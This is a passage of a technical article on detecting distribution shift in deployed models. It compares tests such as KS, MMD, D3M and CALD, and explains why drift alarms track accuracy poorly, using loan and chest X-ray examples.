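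KS was also poor at detecting a shift in a small share of prompts. If 4% of the prompts change, D can't rise by more than 0.04, but a single KS test on two samples of 100 has a threshold of 0.19. In Leong's simulations, 20% of the prompts had to shift for KS to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM adds up weak evidence over a long period, so it could detect a 4% share that reliably, but it took about 930 prompts.

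A betting test had no advantage over KS for abrupt shifts. On 120 streams, KS took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect the shift and the betting test took 35.7, with both using the same 500 reference scores. The betting test raised no false alarms in 40 unshifted streams, but that is too few streams to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 5%. Its false-alarm guarantee also requires knowing the true average score before the shift, and Leong had only an estimate.

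Leong ran MMD on the classifiers' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use internally to represent each prompt. MMD detected the shift in all 120 streams, each time after 100 prompts. The experiment tested only windows that lay entirely after the shift, so 100 prompts was the shortest possible delay and isn't comparable with the delay for KS. The false alarm rate, measured on 30 unshifted windows per classifier, ranged from 0% to 10%.

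The false alarm rate depended heavily on the type of normal traffic. Leong calibrated the KS monitor for the DeBERTa classifier on prompts from one source. When the monitor then ran on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Calibrating on the mixed prompts reduced it to 2.6%.

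## Does an alarm mean that the model has got worse?

An alarm means the data have probably changed. The model may still be as accurate as before, and it can get much worse without any alarm.

Suppose the bank closes some branches, and the share of applications made online rises from 20% to 70%. The PSI for this column is 1.12, more than four times the usual cut-off for rebuilding a model. If the model doesn't use the column, and online applicants are otherwise like branch applicants, its predictions are as good as before.

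A shift can even improve accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, and the self-employed fall from 40% to 20% of applicants, overall accuracy rises from 89% to 92%. As long as the accuracy within each group i stays the same,

change in accuracy = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·accuracyᵢ,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the group's shares before and after the shift. PSI and the other statistics use the shares but not the accuracies, so they can't show even whether accuracy has gone up or down.

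The opposite failure needs a change in P(Y|X). Suppose half the applicants work in offices and default 2% of the time, and half work in hotels and default 8% of the time. The bank lends only to applicants whose estimated risk is below 5%, so only office workers get loans. Then offices start laying people off, and 12% of their workers default. The mix of applicants hasn't changed, so the true value of all five statistics is zero, but the default rate among the bank's borrowers is six times as high. The model also now ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer (with ties counting half), falls from 0.66 to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

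### Harmless shifts in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real images too. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the reference sample contained views from 0° to 175° and the current sample contained views from 180° to 355°, the tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier was no less accurate. The shift between MNIST's official training and test images was also harmless.

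To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest buying a few labels:

1. Train a second classifier to tell the current sample from the reference sample.
2. Pick the current images that it most confidently assigns to the current sample.
3. Have someone label those images.
4. Compare the deployed model's accuracy on them with a standard set by the user.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, this takes one label for every 100 to 1,000 images, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. An accuracy near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points when estimated from 100 labels, but more than nine when estimated from 10, so the lower end of the range is optimistic.

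The check is better as a warning than as an estimate of accuracy. If a tenth of the images are rotated, and the model gets half of those right and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. But the check would give about 50%, because the most unusual images are the rotated ones. It also doesn't help with a pure concept shift, because then no image looks more "current" than any other.

### How closely do shift scores follow accuracy?

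In the chest X-ray study by Kore and colleagues, the classifier's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, although their combined test detected the shift. When they added extra patients from one hospital site, average performance scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases changed more. They conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. For someone who cares mainly about performance, the same result shows that detecting drift is not a reliable way to tell whether the model has got worse.

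The stable AUC is only partly reassuring. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 conditions that the classifier predicts, so the AUC didn't measure how many COVID-19 patients the classifier missed. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such software too.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested MMD on shifts that could not affect the models' errors. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which turns an image into 1,024 numbers and computes its outputs as weighted sums of them. Many changes to these numbers cancel out in every sum, as lower ages and higher incomes can in the bank's score. Badea and colleagues made six such changes, which left the outputs, and therefore the errors, unchanged. MMD detected all six when applied to the internal numbers and none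 when applied to the outputs.

They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. MMD raised an alarm in 97% of cases when run on the internal numbers and in 52% when run on the outputs. To see which signals predicted harm, they measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The average change in the predicted probabilities estimated this rise with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise every time. The signals from the internal numbers were no more accurate than that guess.

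The ranking reversed for other measures of harm. For the loss in AUC, MMD on the internal numbers was the best predictor, and the change in probabilities was worse than guessing. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a signal. However, Badea and colleagues disclose that both classifiers fell short of the study's own quality standard, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 against a required 0.75. Two further models with AUCs of about 0.77 gave the same result for changes that do not alter the outputs.

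Guan and Zhou, who studied tissue images, call input shift an "unsigned" measure because a new scanner or a different stain raises it whether or not the model performs worse.

In tabular data, the link between shift scores and accuracy is probably weaker still. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a reason. People label a picture of a dog as a dog wherever it was taken, but tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. If the bank's data don't include local unemployment, applicants with identical records will default more often in a town whose factory has closed.

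### Testing for disagreement: D3M

Another approach compares the predictions of different models that fit the training data equally well. On familiar data, these models mostly agree. If they disagree more on the current data, the training data no longer determine the right predictions, and the deployed model may be wrong.

An earlier method, Detectron, trains new models for each current batch, which must agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the batch. This is slow, and it requires the training data to be at hand. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids both problems by drawing random variations of the model's predictions:

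1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. Draw a batch of m inputs from held-out reference data. Generate 5,000 random sets of predictions for the batch, and for each set compute the share of inputs on which it differs from the deployed model. Record the largest share.
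3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 batches.
4. Compute the same maximum for a current batch of m inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the recorded values.

For example, suppose m is 10 and the predictions can disagree with the deployed model on at most six current inputs. If only 3% of the reference batches had a maximum of six or more disagreements, a test at the 10% level raises an alarm.

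Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other tests on three harmful shifts: heart patients from different hospitals, the CIFAR-10.1 photos collected to replicate CIFAR-10's test set, and tissue images from a new hospital. The table gives the detection rates at a 10% significance level, with 10 or 50 current inputs.

| Test | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
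|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a permutation test based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between normal distributions fitted to the two samples, but their table of detection rates doesn't include it.

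The new photos in CIFAR-10.1 look so much like the old ones that, with 50 images, the tests for a difference in distribution did about as well as chance. The two disagreement tests detected the shift in at least about three-quarters of cases. With 200 inputs, D3M detected the shift at least 99% of the time on all three data sets.

Several choices favoured D3M. Nguyen and colleagues selected its settings separately for each data set and batch size, partly by how well they detected the shift, which a hospital couldn't do before the shift happened. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on reference data, and counted only those. Even so, the results varied a lot between runs. On the heart data with 50 patients, the detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

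All three shifts in the table are harmful, so the table can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. A model trained on pre-2018 data to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the current data, performance fell clearly, and D3M and every other test detected this.

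### What does disagreement prove?

If there is no concept shift and the true rule for assigning labels is one of the models under consideration, then whenever the deployed model gets worse, at least one accurate model disagrees with it more often than before. This is because a worse model disagrees more often with the true rule, which is itself an accurate model.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof of the converse, which would justify treating disagreement as a sign of harm, doesn't work. The proof requires the disagreement between two models to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change and ε limits the error rate on reference data. But the inputs on which the models disagree are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift meets the condition. Extra disagreement shows that the deployed model might be wrong,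 but it may still be right and the other model wrong.

D3M can also miss real deterioration. It compares the largest disagreement in each period, which may not rise if some accurate models already disagreed strongly with the deployed model on the reference data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate in this case is at most on the order of the false alarm rate. The problem is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer other models then fit the data as well.

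In practice, D3M is also close to a test of the model's confidence. It draws a separate random label for each input from the predicted probabilities. If the model gives its most likely class a probability of 70%, the random label differs from that class about 30% of the time. The disagreement rate therefore rises mainly when the model becomes less confident, and D3M will not raise an alarm if the model is confidently wrong.

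### Alarms on harmful and harmless shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, includes both kinds of shift. It studies prior-fitted networks, which are models pretrained on millions of artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Its method, CALD, briefly retrains the model's final layers to stay correct on some labeled reference data while contradicting the model's original predictions on the current batch. If the batch resembles the reference data, these goals conflict, and the error on the labeled data stays high. If the batch is different, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually low error on the labeled data triggers the alarm.

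They tested CALD and 15 other monitors on 14 data sets, with batches of 128. In seven of the data sets, the shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which they count as harmful. The table shows their published alarm rates, averaged separately over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The last column gives the probability that an alarm signals a harmful shift, assuming that one shift in five is harmful. TabPFN and TabICL are the two prior-fitted networks.

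| Monitor | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts | Probability of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% | 22% |
| BBSD on class probabilities | 88% | 53% | 29% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 26% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 36% |

An alarm from MMD raises the probability that a shift is harmful only from 20% to 22%. In one data set on incomes, the shift increased accuracy by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm there, but 12 of the 15 other monitors, including MMD and BBSD, raised one every time.

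CALD's advantage depends on the model, since CALD was no better than BBSD with TabPFN. The published rates come from learning rates chosen using known shifted data, although a fixed learning rate gave similar results on average. Two of the shifts classed as harmless lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, and many users would want an alarm for drops of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues show that no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, and without labels nobody knows where that region is.

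### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A monitor can also try to estimate accuracy. If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to its predictions for three patients, it should be right about 80% of the time. More generally, accuracy is the average of c(X), the true probability that the prediction for X is correct, and the model's confidence can be used as an estimate of c(X). The bank could similarly estimate the default rate among its new borrowers by averaging their predicted risks.

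A variant handles overconfident models. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's known accuracy on those cases. It then estimates current accuracy as the share of current cases above the same threshold.

Averaging works if the model is calibrated on the current data, meaning that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. A model calibrated on the reference data may not be calibrated on the current data, even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the bank's model predicts a 10% risk of default for every applicant in a group that is half salaried, with a true risk of 6%, and half self-employed, with a true risk of 14%. The model is calibrated for this group because the average true risk is 10%. If the self-employed become 80% of the group, the true default rate rises to 12.4%, but the estimate is still 10%. BBSD would also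 miss this shift, because the model's outputs haven't changed.

The estimate is therefore reliable under covariate shift only if the model is calibrated within every group whose share may change. It fails under concept shift. In the office-worker example, the estimated default rate stays at 2% while the true rate is 12%.

Training a second model to predict the first one's errors doesn't remove the problem. Badea and colleagues tried this with their X-ray classifiers, but the second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, and they consider it too weak to test the approach fairly. They also point out that label-free estimates in general fail when a shift changes only the errors or only the signal.

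### Shift tests as triage

Only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. Their position paper argues that monitoring should consist of statistical tests with known error rates, and that changes in the data and changes in performance need separate tests. The null hypothesis for performance is

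M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment, and τ is the largest drop that doctors would accept. In their scheme, a significant shift leads to a performance test. If performance has fallen, the next step is to find the patients most affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model.

This division of labour suits shift tests because they need little computation. In the study by Badea and colleagues, computing a shift signal for 200 X-rays took at most about six milliseconds once the model had processed the images. The tests also find broken data feeds, which are worth fixing even if accuracy hasn't dropped yet.

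After an alarm, the bank can use old labels to estimate how much worse the model is likely to perform. Leest and colleagues do this by reproducing the observed shift in reference data whose outcomes are known. If a failed database join has set 10% of incomes to zero, the bank can make the same change to a set of old loans, run the model on them and measure how much worse it does. If the applicants themselves have changed, the bank can give more weight to old loans that resemble the new applications. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. The method can't detect a concept shift among the applicants, because the outcomes come from the old period.

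Shift tests also help decide which cases to label. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's new images look unfamiliar, and the model is right on 70% of those and 95% of the rest. If the hospital labels 100 images at random, about 10 will be unfamiliar, and the estimate of accuracy on them will have a standard error of 14 points. If it labels 50 unfamiliar images and 50 others instead, that standard error falls to 6.5 points. The standard error of the overall accuracy estimate, with each group weighted by its true share, rises only from 2.6 to 2.8 points.

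The weights have to be up to date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, because 90% of its patients are men. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the overall rate is 9%. If the patients became 90% women, the monthly check would still show 9%, but the true rate would be about 19%. (They print 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from their counts.) With a shift test, the hospital would know to change its sample.

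Triage fails if the hospital buys labels only after an alarm, because a pure concept shift never causes one. The hospital should therefore also label a random sample at regular intervals. A one-sided 5% test needs about 250 labels to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power. If the hospital tolerates a drop of two points, the test must show that accuracy is below 88%, and detecting the same fall takes about 780 labels.

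A small number of labels can be more useful for judging the old model than for training a new one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains an "audit model" to estimate the probability that the old model is right. In one of its examples, the inputs stay the same but a fixed share of labels becomes random. The audit model then has to learn only one number, the new accuracy, whereas a flexible model retrained on a few such labels might fit the noise.

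Labels are also useful for checking a proposed fix. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a shared label budget to judge whether a change to a deployed model helps. This check matters because a fix can reduce accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN designed to resist drift, accuracy on the shifted data fell by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the data sets where the shift was harmful.

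A hospital can pay a radiologist to label an X-ray today, but the bank has to rely on early signs such as missed first payments. It can compare the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment with the share among earlier borrowers who had the same predicted risk. In the example of the office workers, if a quarter of eventual defaulters miss their first payment and hardly anyone else does, that share would rise from 0.5% to 3%. Among 800 new borrowers, 24 would miss their first payment instead of 4, which is enough to reveal the concept shift about eleven months before the final labels arrive.
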